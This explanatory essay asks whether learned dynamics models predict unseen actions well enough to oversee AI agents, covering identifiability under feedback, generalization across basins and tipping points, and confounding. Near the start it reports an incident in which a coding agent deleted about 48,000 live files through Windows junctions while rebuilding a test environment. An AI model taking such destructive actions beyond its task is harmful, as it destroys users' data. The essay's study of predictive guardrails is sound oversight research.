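# Do learned dynamics models extrapolate to counterfactual situations reliably enough to use for oversight?

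## What is a learned dynamics model, and what is a counterfactual question?

A learned dynamics model predicts how a system will change, often in response to an action. It learns to do this from recorded examples instead of using equations written by an engineer. Researchers build such models for weather, robots and moving fluids, and some now propose using them to oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, has to decide whether to let an agent run a command. The overseer gives the model the command and a description of the current situation, and the model predicts what the command would do. These predictions are useful only if they are accurate for commands and situations that may not be in the training examples.

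The text of a command is often not enough to tell what it will do. In September 2026 a developer reported, in a Reddit post since deleted, that the coding agent Claude Code had destroyed 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it came upon Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders kept elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. The same cleanup would presumably have done no harm on a disk without junctions. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, now supplies its automatic command checker with some of the context that a command's text leaves out. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved changes, the checker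 is given the project's current status, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Other harms appear only after a delay. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's system-wide Python version to get one project running. The project runs, but package managers and services that relied on the old version break. Similarly, deleting log files may cause no problem until somebody needs them for an audit. The paper proposes a predictive guardrail, which predicts the consequences of an agent's proposed action and warns about the action or blocks it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guardrails that give the agent the prediction as advice, which it may disregard, from those that hold an action back until the prediction passes a check.

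### States, actions and the rule between them

The state of a system, s, is a description of it at one moment, complete enough to contain everything about the present that matters for what comes next. The action, a, is what the agent does. The disturbance, e, is whatever else affects the outcome without anyone having chosen or recorded it. The transition rule, F, turns these into the next state:

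s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t), e(t))

where t counts the steps. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a study of what such models can and cannot infer from past events, uses the example of a boat in a hidden current. The boat's position is the state, its heading is the action, the push of the current is the disturbance, and F is the physics of hull and water. For the coding agent, the state is the contents of the disk and of any machine it can reach, the action is the command, and a disturbance might be a colleague saving a file at the same moment.

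A model usually receives only a partial observation of the state, such as a camera image or a directory listing. The listing may not show the junction that matters. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the usual remedy of also giving the model earlier observations and actions, so that it can infer some of what the latest observation leaves out.

Training starts from trajectories, which are records of alternating states and actions. Engineers cut them into single steps and adjust the model until its predicted next state is close to the recorded one, for example by minimizing the sum of squared differences. In Zhu's simplest case the rule is linear, s(t+1) = A s(t) + B a(t) + e(t), and ordinary regression recovers the matrices A and B. Control engineers have long done this and call it system identification. A neural network can replace the matrices when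 the rule is more complicated, but it is still trained to predict one step ahead. The disturbance e(t) is not an input because nobody recorded it. A model trained on squared error therefore learns the average outcome over the disturbances in its data, while a model that outputs probabilities can learn their spread.

To predict further ahead, engineers feed the model's predicted state back in as the next input and repeat. This is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. From the second step on, each input is itself a prediction, so errors can build up.

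Much of the literature loosely calls these systems world models. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that the term has a narrow use among researchers who train agents by reward, where it means a learned transition rule together with a reward predictor. Zhu also finds the term applied to video generators and to models that produce actions along with observations. A language world model is a language model that predicts what an environment, such as a website or a command line, will return after an agent's action.

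### Three questions about one boat

Suppose the boat covers 100 meters through the water in a minute, and the current carries it another 20 meters, north or south with equal probability. No instrument records the current, but the skipper can feel it. When the current runs north, the skipper heads north to take advantage of it, and when it runs south, the skipper heads east.

Predicting means working out where the boat will go if everyone carries on as usual. Half the time it will end up 120 meters north of where it started, and half the time 100 meters east and 20 meters south. The model has to predict the skipper's habits too.

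An intervention question is where the boat would go if somebody set the heading from outside, whatever the skipper would have chosen. If somebody sets it to north, the current is still as likely to run one way as the other, so the boat ends up either 120 or 80 meters north, 100 on average. Looking up past northward headings in the records would give the wrong answer, because all of those trips show 120 meters. This problem is called confounding. A hidden factor, here the current, influences both the action and its outcome. If the skipper had chosen headings by tossing a coin, the records would have shown the 80-meter trips too. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), if the model sees the full state and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome, then looking up an action and setting it give the same answer, and ordinary training can learn that answer from enough suitable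 data.

An individual counterfactual concerns one minute that has already passed. Suppose the skipper headed east and the boat finished 20 meters south of its line. The counterfactual question is where the boat would have finished if the skipper had turned north in the same current. We can infer from the drift that the current was running south, so the answer is 80 meters north. In this method, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, we infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, change the action, and run the rule again with those circumstances held fixed. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses a robot's grasp to illustrate why the circumstances must stay fixed. If the object's mass or friction changes along with the direction of the grasp, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the grasp.

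The answer to "what about north?" is therefore 120 meters for someone consulting the records, 100 meters on average for someone setting the heading, and 80 meters for someone asking about that particular minute.

The last question was easy to answer only because the example gave the rule, including the fact that the current pushes the boat equally far on any heading. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that ordinary records do not settle such questions on their own. At best, they give the range of outcomes for each action separately, but a counterfactual model, as *WhatIf* (2026) describes it, has to link the outcomes of all the candidate actions within one situation.

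Writers on these models often use "counterfactual" more loosely. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning to act from a fixed set of records, uses it for any question about actions that differ from those in the data. Developers of driving models use it in a similar way, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues object to this in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026). In their example, a car pulls out of a side street during a recorded drive, and an investigator asks what the camera would have shown if the recording vehicle had accelerated. A model that receives only the earlier footage and the new trajectory has no evidence of the car. It may produce a plausible drive, and a fair answer to the intervention question, without reproducing the event the investigator wants to understand.

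An overseer deciding whether to approve a command is asking an intervention question, because the command has not run and there is no outcome to learn from. Individual counterfactual questions arise afterwards, when someone wants to know whether another command would have spared the files, or whether the agent chose badly or was unlucky. The proof that ordinary records don't determine the answers to individual counterfactual questions is therefore a problem mainly for investigating incidents. Approving commands in advance is difficult for other reasons, mainly confounding and the limits of the records.

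### Three ways of leaving the training data

Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain the states and actions in a query. A query can fall outside the data's coverage because its state is unlike those in the data. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) studies systems with several separate regions of behavior, where a trajectory that starts in one region stays there. For example, if a tray has two hollows, a year of recordings of a marble rolling around the left one would contain no information about the shape of the right one. With a single hollow, one sufficiently long trajectory can be enough to learn its shape.

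The action may be unfamiliar instead, or the policy, which is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. This can happen even when every state and every action appears somewhere in the data, because some combinations of them may be missing. Developers often collect trajectories from agents pursuing a goal, and *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that such agents pair particular actions with particular states. If a skipper always slows down near rocks, the data will include many records of sailing near rocks and many of sailing at full speed, but none of sailing at full speed near rocks. A new policy's unfamiliar actions also tend to lead the system into unfamiliar states.

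The transition rule itself may instead change, so that the same action in the same state has a different result. This happens when the boat gets a new propeller, or when an update alters what a command deletes. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) covers cases where a system's control parameter, a background setting that shapes its behavior, moves beyond the range in the records. The hardest version involves a tipping point, where a small further change in the setting switches the system to another kind of behavior. To extrapolate to new settings, the model has to capture how a whole family of systems varies with the setting, not just how one system behaves.

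The standard test of a learned model detects none of these failures. Developers set aside some of the records at random, train the model on the rest, and measure its error on the records they set aside. This shows whether the model has merely memorized its examples. But the held-out records come from the same states, policy and rule as the training records, and the error is averaged over them. A model that always gets one kind of command wrong can still score 99.9 percent if that command makes up a thousandth of the records, and a command that never appears in the records doesn't affect the score.

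Testing on held-out records also fails to detect confounding. A model that predicts "120 meters" for every northward heading makes no errors on the skipper's held-out records, but when somebody else sets the heading, it is wrong by 40 meters half the time. Predictions about individual counterfactuals can't be scored at all, because no record contains two outcomes of the same minute.

### What "reliable enough" depends on

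People use learned dynamics models mainly for forecasting, planning and oversight. In forecasting, the model predicts how a system will develop, and sometimes what a decision would change. In planning, an agent compares the predicted results of many possible actions and takes the one that looks best. In oversight, the model's predictions help someone stop or correct another system's actions. A model can be good enough for one use but not another. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore separates three tests: whether predictions match held-out trajectories, whether using the model improves a robot's performance, and whether the model can be trusted as a simulator for ranking or verifying behavior. For example, a model may help a robot only because training it produced a useful internal description of images, while its rollouts remain poor.

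How reliable a dynamics model must be depends partly on the question and how far ahead it has to predict. Predicting the effects of an unusual action is more demanding than forecasting what usually happens next. The effects may also appear many steps later, as when a command deletes logs that are needed for next month's audit. Chen and colleagues therefore avoid long step-by-step simulations and have a language model describe the likely long-term effects directly. This prevents errors from accumulating at each step, but the model must still have learned that audits need logs.

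The severity of a missed harm matters at least as much. Let p be the probability that a command destroys something, L the loss if it does, and c the loss from blocking it. Blocking is worthwhile when pL > c, or equivalently when p > c/L. If blocking delays work by a minute and the command could destroy files that took a thousand hours to make, the overseer should block it at any probability above one in 60,000. A model that cannot distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million is little help with that decision, however accurate it is about ordinary commands. Blocking every command would not work either, because the delays would add up and the agent would stop being useful.

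The last consideration is what the overseer could do instead. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that accounts for this by comparing the predicted risk of harm from acting with the risk from abstaining. It uses the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the system withholds its answer, which can trigger a safe fallback.

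An overseer may also be able to inspect the real state, try the command on a copy of the disk, or ask a person. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A backup also helps, by making L smaller. The developers who discussed the deleted files on Reddit complained that there was no remote copy. With one, a much less accurate prediction would have been good enough.

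## When do recorded trajectories determine the rule that produced them?

Many transition rules can fit the same records but predict different outcomes for states and actions that the records leave out. A model may learn the right rule by luck, or because its designers built in an assumption that happens to be true. The records alone give no reason to prefer that rule, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't change this.

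This is an old problem in system identification. *System Identification Overview* (Ljung, 2013) introduces the field with data from a test flight of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter aircraft. In the simplest case, the engineers already know the form of the rule and need to estimate only its parameters, the numbers in it. The system is identifiable if the estimates approach a correct description as the data grows without limit.

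Whether recorded trajectories determine the rule that produced them depends on the system, the form of the model, the method of estimation and how the inputs were chosen during the recording, according to *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976). The paper treats the inputs as the most consequential in one respect, because an engineer can replace a poor model using the same data but has to repeat the experiment if the inputs were wrong.

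### Records made under feedback

Most machines run under feedback, meaning a controller measures the state and sets the input accordingly. Engineers often can't switch the controller off to collect better data. An unstable system needs it to keep running, and Enqvist points out in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* that interrupting a working process just to identify it may cost too much.

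Suppose x is the height of the water in a tank above its target level, and u is the amount of water that a pump adds, or removes if u is negative. The rule is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

and the controller always sets u = −0.5x. Substituting this into the rule gives x(t+1) = (a − 0.5b) x(t). In the log the excess water halves at every step, so a − 0.5b must be 0.5. The log contains no information about a and b separately, and very different tanks fit it perfectly:

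| a | b | Next state in the log | After ten steps from x = 1, controller off | After one step from x = 1, with 0.1 added to the usual input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5x | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5x | about 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5x | about 58 | 0.7 |

With a = 1 and b = 1, the water level stays the same unless the pump changes it. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the pump does nothing and the excess drains away. With a = 1.5 and b = 2, the excess would grow by half at every step if a powerful pump didn't hold it back. All three rules would predict held-out records without error. But if someone wants to know whether it is safe to switch the controller off, the first rule predicts that the level will not change, the second that the excess will drain away, and the third that the tank will overflow.

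Gustavsson and colleagues give the general form of this example. In every record u + 0.5x equals zero, so we can add any multiple of u + 0.5x to the rule without changing the fit. Adding it once to the rule with a = 1 and b = 1 gives a = 1.5 and b = 2, and subtracting it once gives a = 0.5 and b = 0. Knowing exactly how the controller works doesn't help, and neither do random disturbances to the water level, because the controller responds to them all in the same way and u still equals −0.5x. Knowing a from another source would determine b. This difficulty is separate from confounding, since there is no hidden factor.

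The ambiguity goes away if the pump adds a small random amount w to its usual response, so that u = −0.5x + w. The rule becomes x(t+1) = (a − 0.5b) x(t) + b w(t), so b can be found from the effect of w(t) on x(t+1). In a tank without disturbances, a single nudge of 0.1 is enough to distinguish the candidates, as the last column of the table shows.

With disturbances, the engineer has to average over many nudges. If the disturbances have standard deviation σ and the nudges have standard deviation τ, the uncertainty in b after N steps is roughly σ/(τ√N). If σ and τ are both 0.1, a hundred steps reduce the uncertainty to 0.1. If τ is only 0.01, the engineer needs ten thousand steps for the same precision, and without nudges no number of steps is enough.

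Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal every parameter. Formally, a signal is persistently exciting of order m if no fixed weighted sum of m successive values is always zero. (More exactly, the vector of m successive values times its own transpose, averaged over time, must be a positive definite matrix.) A constant input has only order one, because the difference between successive values is always zero. A heater left at constant power shows what temperature a room settles at, but records made after the room has settled don't show how fast it warms up. A single sine wave has order two, and random noise has every order. Rules with more parameters generally need inputs of a higher order.

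For linear systems, Gustavsson and colleagues prove that adding one independent signal of this kind for each input makes the system identifiable under any linear feedback, provided there is a delay somewhere in the loop and the engineer uses a suitable estimation method. Switching between controllers can also work. If the pump spends half its time at u = −0.25x, the excess shrinks to 0.75 of its size during those periods. The engineer then has two equations, a − 0.5b = 0.5 and a − 0.25b = 0.75, so a and b are both 1.

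In the tank example, anyone who plots u against x will see a straight line and be warned. A more elaborate controller may give no such warning. Whether the records suffice then depends on the order of the true system, which is roughly how many past values its next output depends on. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the engineer has to know this order beforehand and cannot find out from the finished recording whether the system was identifiable.

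*Robust Identification of Process Models from Plant Data* (Goodwin, Agüero and colleagues, 2008) describes a metal caster in which a valve controls the height of molten metal in a mold. A company fitted models to data from the caster's normal operation and used them to design a new controller, which performed very poorly. Unrecorded disturbances had changed the metal's height, and the old controller had moved the valve in response. The relation between valve and height in the data therefore mostly reflected the old controller, and the models had recovered that controller's negative inverse instead of the physics of the caster. In a later experiment, engineers added a test signal to the valve at a few frequencies. They discarded most of the data, keeping only those frequencies, and obtained a model close to the theoretical one.

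Such experiments can be run cautiously. For a simple system with a limit on how much the output may vary, Gustavsson and colleagues calculate that the most informative design keeps a good controller running and adds random noise until the output varies as much as the limit allows. Running the system without feedback is at best equally informative, and usually less so. For an AI agent, the counterpart might be working on a copy of the disk and sometimes running a command that the agent would not have chosen.

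### Selecting a rule from a list of terms

The tank's engineer knew the form of the rule. When the form is unknown, one can list many terms that might appear in the rule and use the data to select a few. The best-known method of this kind is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton and colleagues published in 2016.

The Duffing oscillator makes a good example. With suitable settings, it behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a trough that has two hollows. If x is the ball's position and v its velocity, then

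rate of change of x = v

rate of change of v = −0.5v + x − 0.1x³

and the ball comes to rest at x ≈ 3.16 or x ≈ −3.16, depending on where it starts.

To recover these equations, the engineer records x and v at short intervals and estimates their rates of change from the differences between successive records. The engineer then builds a library of candidate terms, here the ten products of x and v up to the third power: 1, x, v, x², xv, v², x³, x²v, xv² and v³. Calculating every term at every recorded moment gives a table with ten columns, and least squares finds the weights on those columns that best reproduce each rate of change. Most of the weights, ten for each equation, come out small. The algorithm sets every weight below a chosen cutoff to zero, fits the remaining ones again, and repeats this until no more drop out. If all goes well, four of the twenty weights remain, and they give the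 two equations. A cutoff of 0.2, however, would remove the cubic term, without which the second equation describes a hill with no hollows.

SINDy extends easily to systems with actions. *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos* (2026) gives a typical library, which contains the states, the inputs and all their pairwise products. SINDy appeals to control engineers because it produces an explicit formula. According to *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026), if the true rule needs only a few terms from the library, the remaining error is structured and bounded, unlike the opaque error of a neural network.

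The feedback problem also arises here. If a controller computes the input u from the state x, the column for u may duplicate a combination of the columns for x, and the regression cannot separate their effects. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)* (2016) recommends adding a sufficiently large random signal to the input or occasionally kicking the system.

### From one basin to another

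A ball in the trough may never leave the hollow where it starts. Each resting place is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin of attraction. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle or a chaotic pattern. Göring, Hess and colleagues ask in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* when records from one basin are enough to learn the rule in another.

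For library methods, a single suitable trajectory from one basin determines the rule everywhere if the library contains the right terms. The rule has only a limited number of unknown weights, and every moment of the trajectory supplies another equation that they must satisfy. For example, a trajectory in the left hollow of the Duffing trough is enough to find the weight on x³, which also fixes the shape of the right hollow.

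The trajectory is unsuitable if it satisfies an algebraic equation in the library's terms. For example, if it runs around the circle x² + v² = 1, then x² + v² − 1 is zero at every recorded moment, and we can add any multiple of it to the rule without changing the fit. The same problem arose in the tank, where u + 0.5x was always zero. The test is also the same as for persistent excitation. The engineer multiplies the columns of the library table together in pairs, sums each product over the records, and checks whether the resulting matrix sends any nonzero vector to zero. If it doesn't, the trajectory is suitable.

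In one simulated system with two closed orbits, SINDy recovered the whole rule from a trajectory on the inner orbit but got it wrong from one on the outer orbit, which follows an algebraic curve. Some systems have no suitable trajectory. For example, a frictionless spring conserves energy, so each of its trajectories satisfies an algebraic equation. The engineer can still get a unique answer by removing redundant terms from the library, but must decide which ones to remove.

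The theorem's main assumption is that the library contains the right terms. When Göring and colleagues left the cubic term out of the Duffing library, the recovered rule was correct only near the training data, if anywhere. They consider the assumption reasonable for many textbook models in physics, chemistry and epidemiology, but probably false for the climate or the brain. They also note that SINDy fails on many measured datasets from complex systems. A poor fit to the training data is a useful warning that terms are missing. Adding every conceivable term doesn't solve the problem, because when the library is too large, more than one rule again fits the data.

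### What neural networks do in an unseen basin

With a neural network, no one has to guess the rule's terms, since a large enough network can approximate almost any smooth rule. But Göring and colleagues prove that for systems with several basins, under a mild technical condition, infinitely many smooth rules reproduce the dynamics in one basin perfectly and have a substantial error in another.

The proof constructs these rules by starting with the true rule and changing it only inside a small patch of the unseen basin. Within the patch, the true rule blends smoothly into a different rule that has its own resting point, so trajectories passing nearby now stop there. The altered rule is still smooth, and it agrees with the true one everywhere in the training basin. The false resting point can be anywhere in the patch, so there are infinitely many such rules. In the trough example, the change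 is like pressing a small dent into the right hollow. Recordings of balls in the left hollow could not reveal the dent, however long they ran and however the engineer measured the model's error.

This proof shows that bad rules exist, but not that training finds them. Training has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit over others, and that bias could in principle favor the true rule. The Duffing experiments test whether it does.

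Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of model on four trajectories from one basin: a recurrent neural network, a neural ODE (a network that outputs rates of change), and a reservoir computer, which has a fixed random network and learns only the final layer. They trained each kind 50 times and tested the resulting models from a grid of starting points across both basins. The models reproduced the training trajectories but not the dynamics in the other basin. Their error measure compares where the true and predicted trajectories spend their time, so it doesn't penalize a model for being slightly early or late.

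The same kinds of model learned both basins well when trained on trajectories from both, so lack of capacity did not cause the failure. Lack of data did not cause it either, since the recurrent network's error stayed high with more trajectories from the first basin but fell quickly with a modest number from both. SINDy recovered both basins from trajectories in one, but only because its library of candidate terms contained x³.

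The retraining experiment started with 20 recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins, and continued to train each of them 20 times on data from the first basin only. Their error in the second basin rose about 20-fold, while their error in the first stayed largely the same. Training had moved the networks away from a correct solution even though nothing in the data contradicted it.

Göring and colleagues trace this to two biases, one of which is present at the start of training. With the small initial weights that engineers normally use, a recurrent network has a single resting point, and training has to create any others. Larger initial weights produce richer behavior, but the researchers found such networks almost impossible to train.

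The other bias, which they consider more important, comes from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. They examined how the training error changes when the weights of a correct network move slightly. With data from both basins, the error curved upward in about 172 of roughly 500 directions and was flat in about 182. With data from one basin, it curved upward in 103 and was flat in 311. Training doesn't correct movement in the flat directions, so the weights drift and the network loses the second basin. The correct solutions also occupied narrower valleys of the training error than the incorrect ones, and other research suggests that optimizers tend to end up in wide valleys.

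These are small systems, although the unlearning also appeared in a system with two chaotic attractors and in a six-variable model of the atmosphere. The results don't prove that every network must fail in an unseen basin. A preference for simple behavior would even help if the true system had only one attractor. But the engineer cannot tell from records of one basin whether there is another, and published benchmarks give little guidance. Göring and colleagues counted only three cases of systems with several attractors in the 59 papers they surveyed.

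### Across a tipping point

The Duffing experiments leave the rule unchanged and move to an unseen region. In other cases a setting drifts past a tipping point, and a system that once settled down may begin to oscillate or become chaotic. Earlier methods for predicting behavior past that point relied on special conditions, such as a library that already specifies how the setting enters the rule. Trede, Doll and colleagues report zero-shot prediction across tipping points in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, using models given no records from beyond the tipping point.

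One method trains a single network on records from many settings. Training assigns each setting a number called a feature, and the network's weights are the sum of a shared part and a part proportional to the feature. After training, the method fits a power law or a parabola to the features as a function of the known settings. It then extends the curve to a new setting to get that setting's feature, and runs the network with it.

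Their analysis gives two reasons why an ordinary version of this design predicts poorly beyond the training range. First, in an unconstrained network, the setting can influence many weights that have no counterpart in the real system. These influences may be too small to notice within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the distance from it. Second, a single feature links where the resting points lie to how fast nearby trajectories approach or leave them, although the two change separately in many physical systems.

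The remedies are three assumptions about the real system. The first is that the setting multiplies a fixed term in the equations, or at least appears in a single form that a change of variable can turn into a multiplier. The second is that the setting affects only a few of the interactions between the variables, so training penalizes networks in which it affects many. The third, which Trede and colleagues call feature splitting, is that one feature controls the rates of approach and departure and a separate one controls the positions.

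They tested these changes on two simulated systems. The Lorenz-63 system is a three-variable model of air convection with a setting called ρ. They trained on 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, at which every trajectory settles at one of two resting points, and tested on values up to 35, well past the start of chaos near 24. At ρ = 29, a recurrent network with the penalty reproduced the chaotic motion, while the same network without it settled at a resting point. The Selkov system is a two-variable model of how cells break down sugar. They trained only on settings at which it comes to rest. With feature splitting, the models predicted that the system would start to oscillate as the setting fell and come to rest again as the setting fell further.

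The paper plots its errors as curves showing the median over ten trained models. For each setting, the researchers collected the peaks and troughs of one variable in the true and predicted trajectories, then measured how far, on average, one set of values would have to move to match the other. Beyond the training range, the modified models had clearly smaller errors than the standard ones. This error measure tests whether the long-run behavior has the right form and size. It does not test whether the model can predict the system's state at a particular moment, which nobody can do for long in a chaotic system. The diagrams of the Selkov system's transitions come from the best run of each type, so a typical run may look worse.

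Feature splitting accounted for most of the improvement on the Selkov system, and adding the penalty didn't consistently help. On Lorenz-63, splitting alone was not enough, and combining it with the penalty gave the lowest error. Using both seems a sensible default, though two systems are little evidence for it. A user without records from beyond the tipping point couldn't check which remedy a new system needed.

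For networks that predict in discrete time steps, Trede and colleagues also derive a limit on how far to extrapolate. Even if a setting enters the true equations as a multiplier, its effect over a time step includes a squared term, which their network cannot represent. The error from this grows with the square of the setting and the square of the step length. A user can choose a tolerance for this error and use the trained network alone to calculate the range of features that stays within it. The calculation assumes that the network has learned the first-order effect correctly, so it cannot detect an error there.

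This result is consistent with the theorem about unseen basins. Göring and colleagues allow any smooth rule, whereas the later method excludes most of them before training. The Lorenz-63 training data also came from random starting points that led to both resting points, so the models were never tested on an unseen basin. The method had to extrapolate only the effect of the setting, in systems that satisfied its assumptions. Real systems may not satisfy them, as the paper acknowledges.

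Recorded trajectories of computer systems often don't determine the rule that produced them. A program can write equally well to a disk that is 60 or 90 percent full, but writes fail at 100 percent. Records from 60 and 90 percent contain no trend to extrapolate, so a model could predict the failure only if it had learned elsewhere that disks have limited capacity.

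## When can data show what a different action would have done?

The tank's log was uninformative because the controller always responded in the same way. A log can also contain plenty of examples of every action and still mislead about what the actions do. Suppose that human operators watch an automated system and can pause it. Half of the situations they face are dangerous. The operators can tell which ones, but their log records only whether they paused the system and whether harm followed. They pause it in 90 percent of dangerous situations and in 10 percent of safe ones. In dangerous situations, harm follows 40 percent of the time after a pause and 80 percent of the time without one. In safe situations, the figures are 0 and 10 percent. A thousand situations then look like this:

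| | Paused | Harm after a pause | Left running | Harm without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (500) | 450 | 180 | 50 | 40 |
| Safe (500) | 50 | 0 | 450 | 45 |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 180 (36%) | 500 | 85 (17%) |

Only the bottom row appears in the log. A model trained on it will predict harm in 36 percent of cases after a pause and 17 percent without one, and these predictions will be exactly right for future records from the same operators. An overseer who picks the action with the lower predicted harm will therefore stop pausing the system. But pausing lowers the risk in both kinds of situation. If the overseer always paused, harm would follow in 200 of the 500 dangerous situations and none of the safe ones, or 20 percent overall. If the overseer never paused, harm would follow in 400 dangerous situations and 50 safe ones, or 45 percent. Acting on these accurate predictions would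 therefore raise the harm rate from 26.5 percent under the operators' own practice to 45 percent.

Confounding can also make a harmful action look good. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which 74 percent of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32 percent of those who didn't. Yet only 25 percent would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. The physicians had prescribed it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population all have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. About 44 percent survived under the physicians' selective prescribing, more than would under either uniform policy.

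### No hidden confounding, and overlap

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, sets out when ordinary records give the effect of an action. There must be no hidden confounding. This means that, once we know everything the model receives as input, the choice of action tells us nothing more about what each action would lead to. There must also be overlap, which means that the records cover every action we ask about in circumstances like those we ask about. (Yu's remaining condition, consistency, says only that the logged outcome is what the logged action really produced.) Under these conditions

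P(outcome | situation, do(action)) = P(outcome | situation, action)

where "do" marks an intervention. The right-hand side is what a model learns from the log.

If the operators' log had recorded the danger, both conditions would hold. We could then calculate the risk of harm in each kind of situation and average the risks, weighted by how common each situation is. For pausing, this gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0% = 20%. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives the general formula, known as adjustment. The misleading figure of 36% came from weighting the same two risks by 0.9 and 0.1, because nine out of ten pauses happened in dangerous situations.

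Yu proves that confounding and lack of overlap are separate problems by constructing, for each, a pair of environments that produce identical records but respond differently to an action. Recording the danger would not have helped if the operators had paused the system in every dangerous situation. The log would then contain no dangerous situation without a pause, so the risk of harm without one could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Never pausing would lead to harm in somewhere between 5 and 55 percent of all cases, and always pausing leads to harm in 20 percent, so the log wouldn't show which policy was safer. Careful operators tend to produce such logs, because if they block every command that looks destructive, nobody records what those commands would have done.

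The likelihood of hidden confounding depends on how the logged actions were chosen. According to *Counterfactual World Models*, it cannot arise if the choice depended only on information that the model also receives, plus independent randomness. An autopilot that steers from the same camera images as the model meets this condition, even if an unseen current is pushing the boat. A skipper who feels the current does not, because the model lacks that information. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem when a machine learns from the records of machines with better sensors.

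Recording everything that influenced the choice of action is easier for an AI agent than for a person, because developers can log the agent's complete input and give it to the dynamics model. But if a person approves or rejects the agent's commands, that person may act on information that isn't in any log. And if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, even complete logs contain no examples of a different action in that situation.

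### What to do about a confounded log

Without further assumptions, the operators' log gives only wide ranges for the risk of harm. In 18 percent of all situations, the operators paused and harm followed. In the half where they didn't pause, pausing might have led to harm every time or never. The risk if they always paused is therefore between 18 and 68 percent. By the same reasoning, the risk if they never paused is between 8.5 and 58.5 percent. More records of the same kind would not narrow either range.

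Choosing at random whether to pause removes the problem, as random nudges did for the pump. Suppose the operators toss a coin to decide in each of 200 situations. They would expect harm in about 20 of the 100 cases with a pause and 45 of the 100 without one. The difference of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 6, so this small experiment could correct the conclusion from any number of ordinary records. Yu constructs a family of problems with two possible actions in which every method that learns only from the log chooses badly in the worst case, but a single informative trial of an action makes the right choice possible. However, to collect those 200 cases, the operators would have to leave the system running in about 50 dangerous situations, which may be acceptable on a copy of a disk but not in a power station.

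Sometimes the log contains proxy variables, which are indirect traces of the hidden factor. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) use them in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* to recover the expected reward of an action when an unrecorded context influences the actions. They call ordinary model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" in this setting, meaning that it does not converge on the right answer as the data grows. Their method works only if the proxies carry enough information about the context, which is again an assumption about the system.

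### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues arrange the three kinds of question about the boat in a hierarchy they name after Pearl, with prediction (seeing) at the bottom, interventions (doing) in the middle and individual counterfactuals (imagining) at the top. Their main theorem is that for almost every system, complete knowledge at one level is not enough to answer every question at the levels above it. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

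Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but an answer at a higher level requires data from that level or an assumption about how the system works. In the operators' case, the assumption would be that the log contains everything that influenced their choice. Some exceptions matter in practice. For example, if an outcome depends only on the action, with no hidden disturbance, experiments are enough to answer questions about individual cases too.

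### Why one incident is harder than a policy

Suppose the operators left the system running and harm followed. An investigator wants to know whether a pause would have prevented it. The investigator knows every rate in the table with certainty, but not whether this particular situation was dangerous.

Pearl's method, which gave the answer for the boat, takes three steps here:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden danger. Of the 85 harmful cases without a pause, 40 were dangerous, so the probability that this one was dangerous is 47 percent.
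2. Action: set the action to "pause" and change nothing else.
3. Prediction: calculate the outcome, using the 47 percent.

The third step can only give a range for the probability that a pause would have prevented the harm. If the situation was safe, a pause would have prevented it, because harm never follows a pause in safe situations. If it was dangerous, harm follows in 80 of 100 such situations without a pause and 40 of 100 with one, but we don't know whether the 40 are all among the 80. If they are, a pause prevents half of the harmful outcomes. But a pause might also cause harm in all 20 situations that would otherwise have ended well. Then only 20 of the 80 would still end badly, and a pause would prevent three quarters of the harmful outcomes. Combining the safe and dangerous cases, the probability that a pause would have prevented this incident is between 76 and 88 percent.

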